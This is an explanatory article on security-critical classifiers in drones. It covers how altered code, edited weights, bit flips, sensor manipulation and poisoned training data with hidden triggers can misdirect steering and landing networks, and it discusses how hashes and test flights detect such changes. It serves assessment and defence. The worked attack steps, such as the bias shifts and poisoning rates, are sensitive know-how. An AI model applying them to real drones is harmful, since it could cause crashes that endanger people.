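# Security-critical classifiers in drones and attacks on their algorithms and parameters

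## What a drone's classifier consists of and where it can be attacked

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is an aircraft without a pilot on board. Some drones follow a remote operator or a list of GPS positions. Others steer at least partly by what their cameras record, and many of these use a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to one of a fixed set of categories, usually with a score for each. The categories might be "obstacle ahead" and "path clear", and a formula then turns the scores into a speed or a turn. A classifier consists of an algorithm, which people write, and parameters, which are numbers set by training. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters over many labelled example images until the classifier's outputs mostly match the labels. An attacker can change where the drone flies by altering the algorithm, the parameters, or only the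 scene in front of the camera.

### From the camera to the motors

The Crazyflie 2.1, a 27-gram drone about 10 centimetres across, is convenient for tracing how a drone processes a single camera frame, because its designers and users have published nearly every step. In *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs*, Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) fitted it with the AI-deck, a small camera and computing board, and ran a navigation network called PULP-Dronet.

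The camera delivers a low-resolution grey-scale image. In one of the two versions of PULP-Dronet, the program first shifts the brightness values into the number range the network uses. The image then passes through a neural network, a stack of layers that each compute new numbers from those of the previous layer. The network needs about 41 million multiplications per image and processes at most 19 images per second. It outputs a probability of collision, which is a classifier's score, and a steering value on a continuous scale, so strictly speaking only half of PULP-Dronet is a classifier. Both outputs share their weights up to the last layer, so changing a shared weight can disturb both.

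The AI-deck sends the result, in the more compact version just two bytes per image, over a serial line to the processor on the drone's main board. A short program there looks for new data every 5 milliseconds and applies the control rule, the formula that makes a command out of the score. Its core is

v = v_target · (1 − p)²

where p is the probability of collision and v_target the speed the drone would fly on a free path. With a target of 1.5 m/s, a p of 0.1 gives about 1.2 m/s, and a p of 0.9 gives 1.5 centimetres per second. The rule has two refinements. Because the network's output sometimes jumped between above 0.8 and below 0.3 in front of the same obstacle, the program keeps a running total of how far p has exceeded 0.3 and adds a fifth of that total to p. It also smooths the speed, so that each new value counts for 60 percent and the previous command for 40. Smoothing offers little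 protection against a wrong score: if a drone at rest begins to receive p = 0.1 in error, the commanded speed passes 1.1 m/s after three images, less than a sixth of a second at the top frame rate.

The command then goes to the flight controller, the small computer that stabilises the drone and drives its motors. *Controller Diagrams*, from the manual for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, shows the next steps in a larger multicopter. The controller converts position error into a desired velocity, velocity error into an acceleration, the acceleration into a thrust and a tilt of the airframe, the tilt into rotation rates, and the rates into motor outputs.

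On such larger drones, the image preparation, the network and usually the control rule run on a companion computer, a second, more powerful onboard machine. According to PX4's *Companion Computers*, it typically runs Linux and handles the heavy computation, while the flight controller runs the core flight and safety code on its own small operating system. Radio traffic with the ground station and the cloud usually passes through the companion computer, so the machine that holds the weights is often the one most exposed to the outside. On the Crazyflie, by contrast, the control rule runs on the flight controller's side of the serial line, so tampering with the AI-deck alone does not change the control rule.

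The division has exceptions. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that runs on the flight controller itself and replaces the whole chain from position to motors. The network, which has only two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, is a controller and not a classifier, but it shows another way to store weights. Many microcontrollers have no file system, as PX4's *TensorFlow Lite Micro (TFLM)* explains, so a developer converts the network file into source code and builds it into the firmware, the program in the controller's permanent memory. An attacker therefore has no separate weights file to swap. In a test reported in *A 360-Degree Vision Dataset for Learning Yaw Control on GPS-Denied Micro-UAVs* (2026), a small DJI drone instead sent its video over Wi-Fi to an external computer and received turn commands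 back. That drone carried no weights, and its steering depended on the radio link and a computer on the ground.

### What the algorithm and the parameters each contribute

The algorithm is everything in the classifier that people fix: the image preparation, the structure of the network, the decision rule and the control rule, together with the code that runs them. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets and the network computes with. (Autopilot software also uses the word "parameters" for its tuning settings, which are something else.)

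A single artificial neuron is enough to show the difference. Suppose it receives two inputs from an earlier layer: x₁ measures how much open floor the image shows, x₂ how strongly an edge stands out in the middle of it. The neuron computes

z = 0.75·x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.1

and replaces a negative result by zero. If the outcome exceeds 0.2, the program reports "path clear". The instructions to multiply, add, cut off at zero and compare with 0.2 belong to the algorithm. The numbers 0.75, −0.5 and 0.1 are parameters. For an image with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.8, z comes to 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0, and the drone should stop.

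An attacker can change this answer to "path clear" in two ways. Changing the weight 0.75 to 1.5 raises z to 0.3, above the threshold. Reversing the comparison in the code makes scores below 0.2 count as clear. The reversed comparison inverts the answer for nearly every image and would show up on a first test flight. The altered weight is harder to notice. It has no effect on an image without open floor, where x₁ is zero, and little effect where x₁ is small, so a tester who happens to use only such images finds nothing wrong.

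A real network repeats this arithmetic with so many numbers that nobody can infer a purpose from the individual ones. PULP-Dronet's weights fill 0.32 megabytes at one byte each, so there are roughly 320,000 of them. Changing only the parameters can change how well a network performs, even when the algorithm stays the same. In a harmless example, Niculescu and colleagues trained the same network structure twice, once on existing collections of about 71,000 images and once with about 1,300 images from the drone's own camera added. On test images from that camera, the accuracy of one version of the network rose from 83.6 to 90.0 percent.

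The algorithm includes some numbers as well as code. The 0.3 and the 60 percent in the Crazyflie's control rule belong to it because people chose them. The scaling constants that turn the two transmitted bytes back into a probability and a turning rate are harder to place, because they come from converting the trained network but are stored in the main board's firmware. A check that covered only the weights on the AI-deck would miss a change to these constants, and a wrong constant would distort every command.

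### When a classifier is security-critical

A classifier is security-critical when an attacker who changes its output can change how the drone flies, and no independent check stops the resulting command. Both conditions depend on the whole drone, so the same network can be security-critical on one drone and harmless on another that only uses it to sort photographs after landing.

The first condition holds on any drone built like those above. *FIRA*, by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, describes the usual arrangement, in which learned models handle high-level tasks such as following a target and conventional control software executes their commands. The second condition needs more care because autopilots do contain checks, so whether it holds depends on what those checks test.

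PX4 has an operating mode for commands from a companion computer. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* specifies that the companion computer must send a "proof of life" signal at least twice a second. If the signal stops, PX4 leaves the mode and lands or takes some other emergency action. The signal shows that the companion computer is still transmitting, but it continues as normal if the computer's weights have been altered. PX4 also caps speed, tilt and thrust at several points in its control chain. Those caps keep commands within what the aircraft can fly, but they don't block a command to fly slowly into a wall.

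A check on the content of the command would need its own evidence about the surroundings. PX4's *Collision Prevention* describes a similar check, in which the autopilot reads distance sensors, slows the drone as it nears an obstacle, and by default blocks movement in directions for which it has no data. PX4 documents this function for Position mode, in which an operator commands the direction, and the protection ends when the drone switches to another mode. The function can also take its distance data from the companion computer, but then it is not independent of an attacker who controls that computer.

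The Crazyflie had no such backup. Apart from the camera, its add-on boards carried an optical-flow sensor and a distance sensor, both pointing at the ground, so it could detect an obstacle ahead only through the network. In one braking test, the drone was flying at 1.41 m/s when an obstacle appeared 1.5 metres ahead, and it stopped 0.42 metres short. It covers that distance in 0.3 seconds at that speed, so a network that reported a free path for 0.3 seconds longer, or about six images at its top rate, would have left no margin if the drone had then braked as before.

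### How the drone stores weights, and what one bit is worth

Training usually produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. For small processors, developers convert these into a quantized model, whose weights are short integers. These often have 8 bits, which makes the model a quarter of its original size. The conversion divides the range of the weights into equal steps. If the weights lie between α and β and each gets N bits, each step is (β − α)/(2ᴺ − 1). For 8-bit weights between about −1 and 1, that is 2/255, or roughly 0.0078.

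The bits of an 8-bit signed integer have the values −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the number 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the top bit from 0 to 1 gives 10000101, which represents −128 + 5 = −123. With the step size above, and with a stored 0 representing a weight of 0, the flip changes a weight from 0.04 to −0.96.

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value (for ordinary numbers) is ±1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127). A weight of 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 126 (01111110 in binary). Flipping the lowest exponent bit changes the field to 127 and doubles the weight. Flipping the highest bit instead changes the field to 254 and the weight to 1.5 × 2¹²⁷.

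| Format | Stored value | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit signed integer | 5 | lowest | 4 |
| 8-bit signed integer | 5 | highest | −123 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.75 | lowest fraction bit | about 0.75000006 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.75 | sign bit | −0.75 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.75 | lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.75 | highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

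Quantization thus limits the change from a single bit flip to 128 steps, half the range of the weights, whereas flipping one exponent bit in a floating-point weight can produce a number far larger than any other in the network. The smaller change is harder to detect, however, because a simple range test catches 2.6 × 10³⁸ but not −123, which is an ordinary value for an 8-bit weight.

The effect of changing a weight also depends on which copy is changed. The AI-deck has permanent Flash memory and a separate working memory, and during flight its program moves weights into memory on the processor chip, layer by layer and in small pieces. An error in Flash returns on every flight, while an error in a working copy lasts only until the program overwrites it. Inspecting the original file afterwards won't reveal an error in a working copy, because the file is unchanged.

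### Where an attacker can get in

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by what the attacker can do. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev names control over the training set, the model or the source code as such capabilities, along with query access, the ability to submit inputs and observe the outputs. For a classifier on a drone, the points of access are these, in the order of the model's life:

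1. Training data. The attacker has to get altered or mislabelled examples into the collection before training, and needs no access to the drone. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) gives a lack of data validation as the precondition.
2. Model file. The attacker needs write access to a place where the finished weights lie, such as the developer's storage, a download site or the companion computer's disk. Where the weights are part of the firmware, as in the system of Hegre and colleagues, the attacker has to replace the firmware.
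3. Update channel. The attacker has to produce a modified update and get the drone or its operator to install it. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, describe how an attacker can start from an official firmware update, take it apart, change it and reassemble it. A drone that verifies a digital signature before installation closes this route unless the attacker also obtains the signing key.
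4. Memory during flight. One route is Rowhammer, a memory fault in which repeated access to some rows of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. It requires a susceptible chip and, in the usual form, a program of the attacker's on the same computer. Another is fault injection, for example a brief disturbance of the supply voltage, which requires physical access. Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Glitch in the Sky*, assume an attacker who hides a small circuit board inside the flight controller's housing before delivery.
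5. Program code. The attacker must be able to run or replace code on the companion computer or the flight controller, through a stolen login, a software flaw or rewritten firmware. Shrestha and colleagues note that injected code can falsify sensor readings as well as change the control algorithms. On PX4 drones the emergency routines sit in the same firmware as the flight control.
6. Sensor input. The attacker needs no access to the drone's computers, only the ability to put something in front of the camera or to send false signals to another sensor. Knowledge of the weights makes it easier to work out what to show. If the drone continues its training in flight, the same access reaches the parameters as well, and Huang and colleagues assume exactly this attacker, one who manipulates the surroundings and runs no code on the aircraft.

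## A trail-following classifier, and why both of its parts need assessment

An attacker who can access only a drone's program code and one who can access only its classifier's weights may be able to cause the same wrong turn. A research drone from 2017 illustrates this well because its steering rule fits on one line and its developers released both the code and the trained networks. Smolyanskiy, Kamenev and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA built the drone to follow forest footpaths without GPS, and described it in *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

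### How the trail drone works

The drone's classifier, TrailNet, sorts each camera image by view direction (whether the drone faces left of the trail, along it, or right of it) and by lateral offset (whether the drone is left of the trail's centre, on it, or right of it). For each of the two, it outputs three scores that add up to 1.

An earlier trail classifier by Giusti and colleagues had only the view categories, which Smolyanskiy and colleagues explain were not enough. A drone flying parallel to a trail but close to its edge is facing the right way, so a view-only classifier does not make it turn, and it eventually hits a branch.

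Smolyanskiy and colleagues trained the classifier to recognise view direction using footage that Giusti and colleagues had recorded on hikes in the Swiss Alps with three head-mounted cameras, one aimed straight ahead and the others 30 degrees to either side. Those cameras were too close together to show what a trail looks like from its edge, so for the offset, Smolyanskiy's team fixed three cameras half a metre apart on a one-metre bar and drove it on a Segway along the middle of trails in the Pacific Northwest.

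In both collections, the camera that took an image determines its label. Every image from the left-pointing camera is labelled "facing left", so nobody had to judge the images one by one. However, anyone who swapped the left and right cameras' video folders before training would teach the network to confuse left with right, without touching the drone's software.

The network has 18 layers and about 10 million parameters. The team first trained everything except the offset output on the Alpine footage, then froze those weights and trained only the offset output on its own footage. So nearly all of TrailNet's weights depend on images that somebody else collected.

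Training minimises a number called the loss, and here the choice of loss turned out to matter in flight. For each group of three categories it is

L = −Σ pᵢ ln yᵢ − λ₁(−Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ) + λ₂ φ(y)

where yᵢ is the network's score for category i, pᵢ is the label, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weighting factors. The first term falls as the score of the correct category rises. The labels are slightly softened, so the best possible score is a little below 1. The second term rewards scores that are spread over several categories. The third applies only to the offset group and penalises confusing left with right: if the drone is in fact on the right, φ is the score for "left".

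The team softened the labels and added the second term because its original network was so strongly biased towards flying straight that the drone turned too late on the trail. That network gave the winning category a score of 0.9 to 0.99 and left almost nothing for the others. The less confident version flew better with the same steering rule.

In flight, a single forward-facing camera sends 30 images per second to the companion computer, a small NVIDIA Jetson TX1. TrailNet takes 11 milliseconds to process each image. A control program on the same computer turns the scores into an angle, places a waypoint a short distance ahead at that angle, and sends the waypoint to a flight controller running PX4.

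### How well it flew

The team compared five networks on a 250-metre zigzag trail that was not in the training footage. It measured "autonomy", the share of the time when no operator had to intervene to keep the drone from hitting trees or bushes beside the trail. TrailNet scored 100 percent, compared with 88 percent for ResNet-18, the standard design from which TrailNet derives, and 80 percent for the view-only network of Giusti and colleagues. The drone also used TrailNet to fly a hilly one-kilometre trail. These trails were about 1.5 metres wide, and the drone flew one to two metres above the ground.

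In another experiment, the drone flew at 2 m/s along a straight trail, and the team forced it to rotate for two seconds at three points. It soon returned to the trail when using TrailNet, but with a view-only version of ResNet-18 it hardly corrected its course and followed the path the disturbance had put it on.

The drone had some protection against bad steering. An operator could override the network at any time. A second network looked for people, animals and cars and made the drone stop and hover when one filled enough of the image, and a third program estimated distances from the moving camera's images. These safeguards would help somewhat against altered TrailNet weights, although the object detector ran only once a second, in which time a drone at 2 m/s covers two metres. The two programs would help less against an attacker who controls the companion computer, because both ran on it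 and used the same camera, which left the operator with the remote control as the only check outside that computer.

### One wrong turn, produced in two ways

The steering rule is

α = β₁(v_right − v_left) + β₂(o_right − o_left)

where the v are view scores, the o are offset scores, and β₁ and β₂ are both 10°. A positive α is a counterclockwise turn, to the left. So if the drone faces right of the trail, v_right is large, α is positive, and the drone turns left, back towards the trail. Clemson Autonomous Systems' *Technical Summary*, by a group that tried NVIDIA's software on its own drone, reproduces the line of code that does this. In that line the two gains are variables of the control program. They belong to the algorithm, and the network's weights don't contain them.

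Suppose, for example, that the drone faces somewhat right of the trail, with view scores of 0.1 for left, 0.2 for centre and 0.7 for right. The offset scores are balanced, so the second half of the formula is zero. The command is 10° × (0.7 − 0.1) = +6°, which correctly turns the drone left.

One attacker edits the code to put a minus sign in front of β₁. The scores stay the same, but the command becomes −6°, so the drone turns further away from the trail.

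Another attacker leaves the code alone and changes one weight. The last layer of a classifier computes a raw number z for each category. Part of z is a constant called the bias, like the 0.1 in the single neuron described earlier. In the usual design, a category's score is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the categories. The attacker adds 3.43, the natural logarithm of 31, to the bias of the "left" view output, which multiplies that category's e^z by 31. The three scores were in the proportion 0.1 : 0.2 : 0.7, which now becomes 3.1 : 0.2 : 0.7. Dividing these numbers by their sum, 4, gives the new scores of 0.775, 0.05 and 0.175. The command is 10° × (0.175 − 0.775), which is again −6°.

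If the drone was facing 6° to the right of the trail, it now faces 12° to the right. If nothing corrected this, a drone flying at 2 m/s from the middle of a trail 1.5 metres wide would reach the edge after about 3.5 metres, in less than two seconds. The offset half of the formula still works and starts to steer the drone back as it drifts. But when the offset difference is 0.6, the two halves only cancel out, and the drone keeps flying at an angle towards the trees.

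A reviewer who reads the code will find the reversed sign but not the altered bias, because changing the bias leaves the code intact. A hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes when the file does, exposes the altered bias if someone recorded the correct hash beforehand. The hash does not reveal the reversed sign, because that attack leaves the weights file unchanged.

A test flight runs both parts together, but it could expose either change only if the drone gets into a situation where that change makes a visible difference. The next table shows both changes in three situations, all with balanced offset scores.

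| The drone faces | View scores (left, centre, right) | Correct command | Sign reversed in the code | Bias raised in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right of the trail | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | +6° | −6° | −6° |
| along the trail | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0° | 0° | −7.5° |
| left of the trail | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −6° | +6° | −9.8° |

The reversed sign has no visible effect while the drone flies perfectly straight. If the drone only has to recover from facing left, the raised bias is also hard to notice, because the drone still turns the correct way, just too sharply. But real flights vary more, and both changes are crude enough that the first winding trail would probably expose them.

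A careful attacker would make the change take effect only in a situation that testers are unlikely to encounter. This takes one extra condition in the code, but doing it in the weights requires training. The landing-pad classifier in the next section, for example, was trained to misbehave only when a trigger is in view.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody approved. If the weights were already bad when they were approved, the hash still matches. Assessing the parameters therefore has to include where they came from and how the network behaves.

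NVIDIA's own use of the software shows how much the behaviour depends on the network's weights. The *Redtail project* (2017) offered the control code and several pre-trained networks, and users could also train the networks from scratch on public data. According to a release post by NVIDIA, the team used the same framework to train a drone to follow railway tracks, and ported the system to a wheeled robot that drove along office hallways. A buyer could therefore not determine from the control code alone whether the drone would follow a footpath or a railway.

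### Other designs from the same years

The trail drone computes an angle from scores. In an earlier system, described in Kim and Chen's *Deep Neural Network for Real-Time Autonomous Indoor Navigation* (2015), the classifier's categories are themselves flight commands: move forward, move right, move left, spin right, spin left, and stop. An expert pilot flew a small commercial quadcopter through seven indoor locations, and the researchers stored each camera image with the pilot's command at that moment. The dataset contained about 175,000 images, including copies with added noise, and a little over half were labeled "move forward". The network ran on a laptop, which received the video over Wi-Fi and sent commands back.

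The drone had to fly along a corridor or around a corner and stop at a book bag. It succeeded in 7 or 8 of 10 attempts at each of four test locations, two of which were new to the network. At a fifth location, which had dim light and a largely glass wall, it succeeded in 60 percent of attempts.

The control rule here is little more than a list that pairs each category with a command. Swapping "move left" and "move right" in that list corresponds to reversing the sign, and editing a bias works as before. As a precaution, the program made the drone hover and wait for the next image if the classifier's confidence was low. This helps with unclear pictures but does little against altered weights, because the confidence is computed from those weights, and raising a bias enough also raises the confidence.

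A change to the training code can corrupt the classifier's parameters. Developers often enlarge an image collection by mirroring the pictures. Kim and Chen switched this off because a mirrored "move right" image shows a scene in which the drone should move left, but keeps its old label. Smolyanskiy and colleagues mirrored their images and swapped the labels to match. If someone removed the swap from the training script, the fault would end up in the weights and leave no trace in the code that flies on the drone, so a review of the algorithm that covers only the flight software would miss it.

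Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018), in *DroNet*, designed the ancestor of the PULP-Dronet network described earlier. DroNet has the same two outputs, and its collision probability sets the speed:

v_k = (1 − α)·v_(k−1) + α·(1 − p)·V_max

Here p is the collision probability for the current image, V_max is the top speed, and α, set to 0.7, determines how quickly the speed follows a new score. (This α is not the trail drone's angle.) The researchers note that p isn't strictly a probability, only an index of how certain the network is.

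DroNet's developers considered it too dangerous to collect training flights among traffic, so they trained its steering on a public collection of car footage and its collision score on footage from a bicycle. They labelled about 32,000 bicycle images by hand, using 0 for far from an obstacle and 1 for very close to one. DroNet classified 95.4 percent of the test images correctly. On the longest of three outdoor courses, it flew 245 metres on average before stopping or colliding, against 75 metres for an older method that used only collision probabilities. The older method did slightly better in an indoor corridor, with 31 metres against 27, and DroNet failed in a forest without a visible path.

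An attacker can keep the drone from braking by changing either the code or the weights. For an obstacle where p should be 0.95, the drone should settle at 5 percent of its top speed. If the attacker replaces (1 − p) with p in the code, it settles at 95 percent. If the attacker instead lowers the bias of the collision output by 5.14, and the output has the usual logistic form, p falls to 0.1 and the drone settles at 90 percent.

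DroNet ran on a computer on the ground, with a Wi-Fi link to the drone. Palossi, Conti and Benini (2019), in *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine*, moved it onto a Crazyflie. They stored each weight in 16 bits, which halved the memory to about 0.6 megabytes, and ran the network on an added processor to avoid disturbing the microcontroller that keeps the drone stable. The drone flew 113 metres through unfamiliar corridors at an average of 0.5 m/s, although the researchers had to put white tape on the floor to get it around a U-turn. The flight ended at glossy paint because the network kept scoring the reflections as a likely collision.

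Niculescu and colleagues later produced the 8-bit version. Their paper is dated 2026, but the network is older, because *Distilling Tiny and Ultra-fast Deep Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation on Nano-UAVs* (2024) already uses it as the baseline to improve on.

The three versions use networks with nearly the same structure but different speed rules. Loquercio and colleagues slow the drone in proportion to p. Palossi and colleagues do the same but set the target speed to zero once p exceeds 0.7. The third version multiplies the speed by (1 − p)². For p = 0.8 and a top speed of 1.5 m/s, the three rules give 0.3, 0 and 0.06 m/s, ignoring smoothing and other corrections. An assessor who knew only that the network scores an obstacle at 0.8 couldn't tell whether the drone stops.

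### What steers comparable drones in 2025 and 2026

Newer forest drones use trained networks differently from these older designs, or not at all. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone with a stereo camera that measures depth. One network compresses each depth image into 128 numbers. A second network uses these numbers and the drone's own motion to estimate the probability of collision for each of 256 possible short movements, combining 8 vertical speeds with 32 turning rates. From the safest movements, the program picks the one that best fits the direction of the goal. This process repeats ten times a second.

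A learned collision score still determines where the drone flies, so both the algorithm and the parameters still need assessment. An attacker could target the algorithm by reversing the comparison that looks for the lowest risk, or target the parameters by changing the weights to understate the risk of one particular movement. Unlike the earlier drones, this one has a separate safety module that uses geometry to filter out unsafe movements. If the module works as intended, a falsely low score is no longer enough to fly the drone into a tree. However, the module is code in the same onboard software system as the networks, so it protects much better against altered weights than against someone who can edit programs there.

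Karhunen, from the same Finnish institute, led work on a drone that steers without a trained network, described in *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues, 2025). The drone maps its surroundings in three dimensions with a laser scanner. A search algorithm finds the shortest free path through the map, and a controller computes how to fly along it. This steering chain has no trained weights to alter, so an assessor can concentrate on the code, its settings and the sensor.

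The small DJI drone in *A 360-Degree Vision Dataset for Learning Yaw Control on GPS-Denied Micro-UAVs* (2026) still relied on Kim and Chen's arrangement, with the network running on a computer on the ground.

### Is a test of the whole drone enough?

A sceptic could object that code and weights don't need separate assessments, because what matters is how the drone flies, and a test flight covers both parts at once, including how they work together.

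The trail drone shows that an assessment without flight tests can rank two networks in the wrong order. ResNet-18 classified 92 percent of a set of test images correctly, and TrailNet only 84 percent. Anyone judging by image accuracy would have chosen ResNet-18, and an operator would then have had to take over for 12 percent of the time on the 250-metre trail. The harm from overconfident scores also became apparent only in flight.

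But a test flight provides little evidence about situations it doesn't include. Karhunen and colleagues flew the same improved system in two forests. At a target speed of 2 m/s, it completed 15 of 15 flights in the medium-difficulty forest and 5 of 15 in the difficult one. Tests at that speed in the first forest alone would have shown no failures. The failures in the second forest happened without an attacker. An attacker would deliberately choose a situation that the testers are unlikely to think of.

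The small number of flights is also a problem. At the usual 95 percent confidence, fifteen successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18 percent. Many published systems have been tested far less. Of the 15 earlier studies that Karhunen and colleagues list, ten reported flights in a real forest, four of those ten reported only one, and only four of the 15 gave a success rate. Even a good test flight provides little variety. Flying along 250 metres of trail at 2 m/s produces about 3,750 camera images, most of them nearly identical to the one before.

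A test result also applies only to the exact code and weights that were flown. The March 2018 version of NVIDIA's trail software added support for 8-bit quantized networks. Adopting such an update changes both the code and the weights, so the earlier flights no longer cover the system. Repeating every flight after every update takes far more work than comparing a hash or reading the changed lines of code. These checks also show which part changed, whereas a crash doesn't show whether the code or the weights were at fault.

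The objection is correct that separate checks can't replace running the parts together. Suppose a developer retrains TrailNet with the image folders in a different order, so that the first view score now means "right" and the third means "left". The weights are genuine, their hash is correct, and the code is unchanged and contains no error, yet every correction of the view direction goes the wrong way. A workbench test can reveal this without a flight. Given one photograph taken by a camera pointing to the right of a trail, the complete program should produce a positive angle.

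## A landing-pad classifier trained with a hidden trigger

An attacker who wants a classifier to fail only in a rare situation doesn't have to edit any weights. It is enough to plant suitable examples in the training data, which researchers call data poisoning, and let the developer's own training do the rest. The result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the camera image. Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, tried this on a network that recognises landing pads from the air. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.)

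### How poisoned images write a backdoor into the weights

The attacker takes some training images, adds the same mark to each, and gives them a false label. A good landing pad with a small chessboard on it might get the label "unsafe". The developer, who doesn't know this, trains on the whole collection. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write the total error that training then minimises as a sum of two parts, here in slightly simplified notation:

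Σ_clean L(f(x), y) + Σ_poisoned L(f(x′), y′)

Here f is the network, L is the loss, x and y are an unmarked image and its true label, and x′ and y′ are a marked image and its false label. The training program cannot distinguish the two parts. To get a low error on both, the network has to learn that the mark overrides everything else in the picture.

A single neuron shows how training can store the trigger in a weight. Suppose the neuron computes the probability that a pad is safe as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = 3·x₁ + w·x₂. The input x₁ is 1 for a clear pad, x₂ is 1 if a chessboard is in view and 0 otherwise, and w starts at zero. Each training step changes w by −r·(p − y)·x₂, where r is a small positive constant and the label y is 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". An image without a chessboard has x₂ = 0, so it doesn't change w. A clear pad with a chessboard and the label "unsafe" starts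 with p = 0.95 and y = 0, so it lowers w. Once w reaches −6, the neuron gives a clear pad with a chessboard a probability of 0.05, but still gives a clear pad without one 0.95.

In a real network the backdoor is usually spread over many weights. The code is unchanged, and a hash recorded after the poisoned training still matches.

Inspecting the training images can expose false labels, but not every attack uses them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes "clean-label" poisoning, in which every image keeps a correct label and the attacker manipulates only the pixels. It also defines the two most important measures of an attack, the poisoning rate (the attacker's share of the training examples) and the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that receive the answer the attacker wants). In BadNets, the best-known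 early attack, a visible patch on a few training images gave a success rate close to 100 percent and left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged.

Adding examples to a dataset may not be hard. Many robotics datasets now accept contributions from anyone, according to *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2024).

### What the landing-pad experiment found

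Ahmari and colleagues flew a custom-built hybrid aircraft over various landing pads and extracted more than 5,000 images from the flight videos. They used 60 percent for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. They considered chessboard patterns of 5×5, 10×10 and 15×15 as triggers, and chose the 5×5 because it caused errors while being hard to notice. They added it to 30 percent of the training images, or roughly 900 of 3,000.

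The network is based on VGG16, a standard image classifier pretrained on a large collection of general photographs. The team replaced its final layers and trained only the new ones for 120 passes through the data, then also trained the last four layers of VGG16 for another 120 passes. The finished network has 15,241,025 parameters. It correctly classified 96.4 percent of clean test images, and 73.3 percent when the test data contained the trigger.

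The network still classified nearly three quarters of the triggered images correctly, which suggests but doesn't establish that the backdoor is weak compared with BadNets. The paper reports no attack success rate, and one can't be calculated from accuracy without knowing which images were in the triggered test set.

The number of categories matters here too. The paper doesn't state it, but the parameter count gives a strong hint. The part of VGG16 that the team kept has 14,714,688 parameters. A new layer of 1,024 neurons would add 525,312 and a single output neuron 1,025, which comes to exactly 15,241,025. So the network probably makes one yes-or-no decision, and some test images may already belong to the category that the trigger is meant to force. Three possible test sets lead to very different conclusions:

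| Assumed composition of the triggered test set | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|
| All images carry the trigger, and the attacker's answer is wrong for all of them | at most 27 percent |
| All images carry the trigger, but the attacker's answer happens to be correct for half of them | about 53 percent |
| Only 30 percent carry the trigger, as in training, and the attacker's answer is wrong for all of these | about 81 percent |

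The paper also gives no baseline from an unpoisoned network. The 96.4 percent comes from the poisoned network, so it is unclear whether the poisoning reduced accuracy. The backdoor may not account for the whole drop to 73.3 percent, because a chessboard on a landing pad might also lower an unpoisoned network's accuracy. If an unpoisoned network scored 85 percent on the same triggered images, about half of the drop would have occurred without the poisoning.

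The clean result may also overstate the classifier's accuracy. Neighbouring video frames look almost the same, and the paper doesn't say whether the team kept all the frames of one video in the same part of the split. If the team didn't, many test images had near-copies in the training set.

The paper is also unclear about which network the team tested. According to the abstract, the team assessed drones "using the DroNet framework", but the method section describes VGG16. DroNet, the steering network from the previous section, is a different design. The landing-pad network has almost 50 times as many parameters as DroNet's descendant PULP-Dronet. The result is therefore weak evidence of how DroNet would respond to poisoned data.

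A poisoning rate of 30 percent is high for an attacker who can only contribute images. Someone who uploads a few pictures to a public collection won't reach it, but a company that supplies the whole dataset could.

The team added the chessboards to stored images and tested the poisoned network on stored images, not on a flying drone. In an actual landing, the effect would depend on the control rule and on which way the classifier errs. If the drone mistakes a safe pad for an unsafe one, as in the paper's example, it might hover or fly elsewhere until its battery runs low. The opposite error could make it land on an obstacle. A descending drone also photographs the pad many times from different heights, and the experiment doesn't show whether a chessboard painted on the ground would work in enough of those images.

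### When a physical trigger keeps working

The most detailed recent evidence on trigger size comes from object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and assign each box a category. Liu and colleagues trained a detector with a trigger 50 pixels wide, always in the top-left corner of the image. The attack succeeded 87 percent of the time with the trigger at that size and position, about 70 percent when the trigger was enlarged to 100 pixels, and less than 10 percent when it was reduced to 10 pixels.

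An object's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. If a mark on a pad is 50 pixels wide from a height of 10 metres, it is 10 pixels wide from 50 metres and 100 pixels wide from 5 metres. A trigger that appeared at one size in training could therefore fail when the drone is high above the pad and start working as it descends.

Position mattered even more. An ordinary corner trigger, meant to get every object labeled a "person", succeeded 85 percent of the time in the corner but only 4 percent on average over positions across the whole image. Liu and colleagues then used photographs of a mug from several angles as the trigger and varied its size and position during training. This raised the average over all positions to 83 percent, with a randomly chosen view of the mug at each position.

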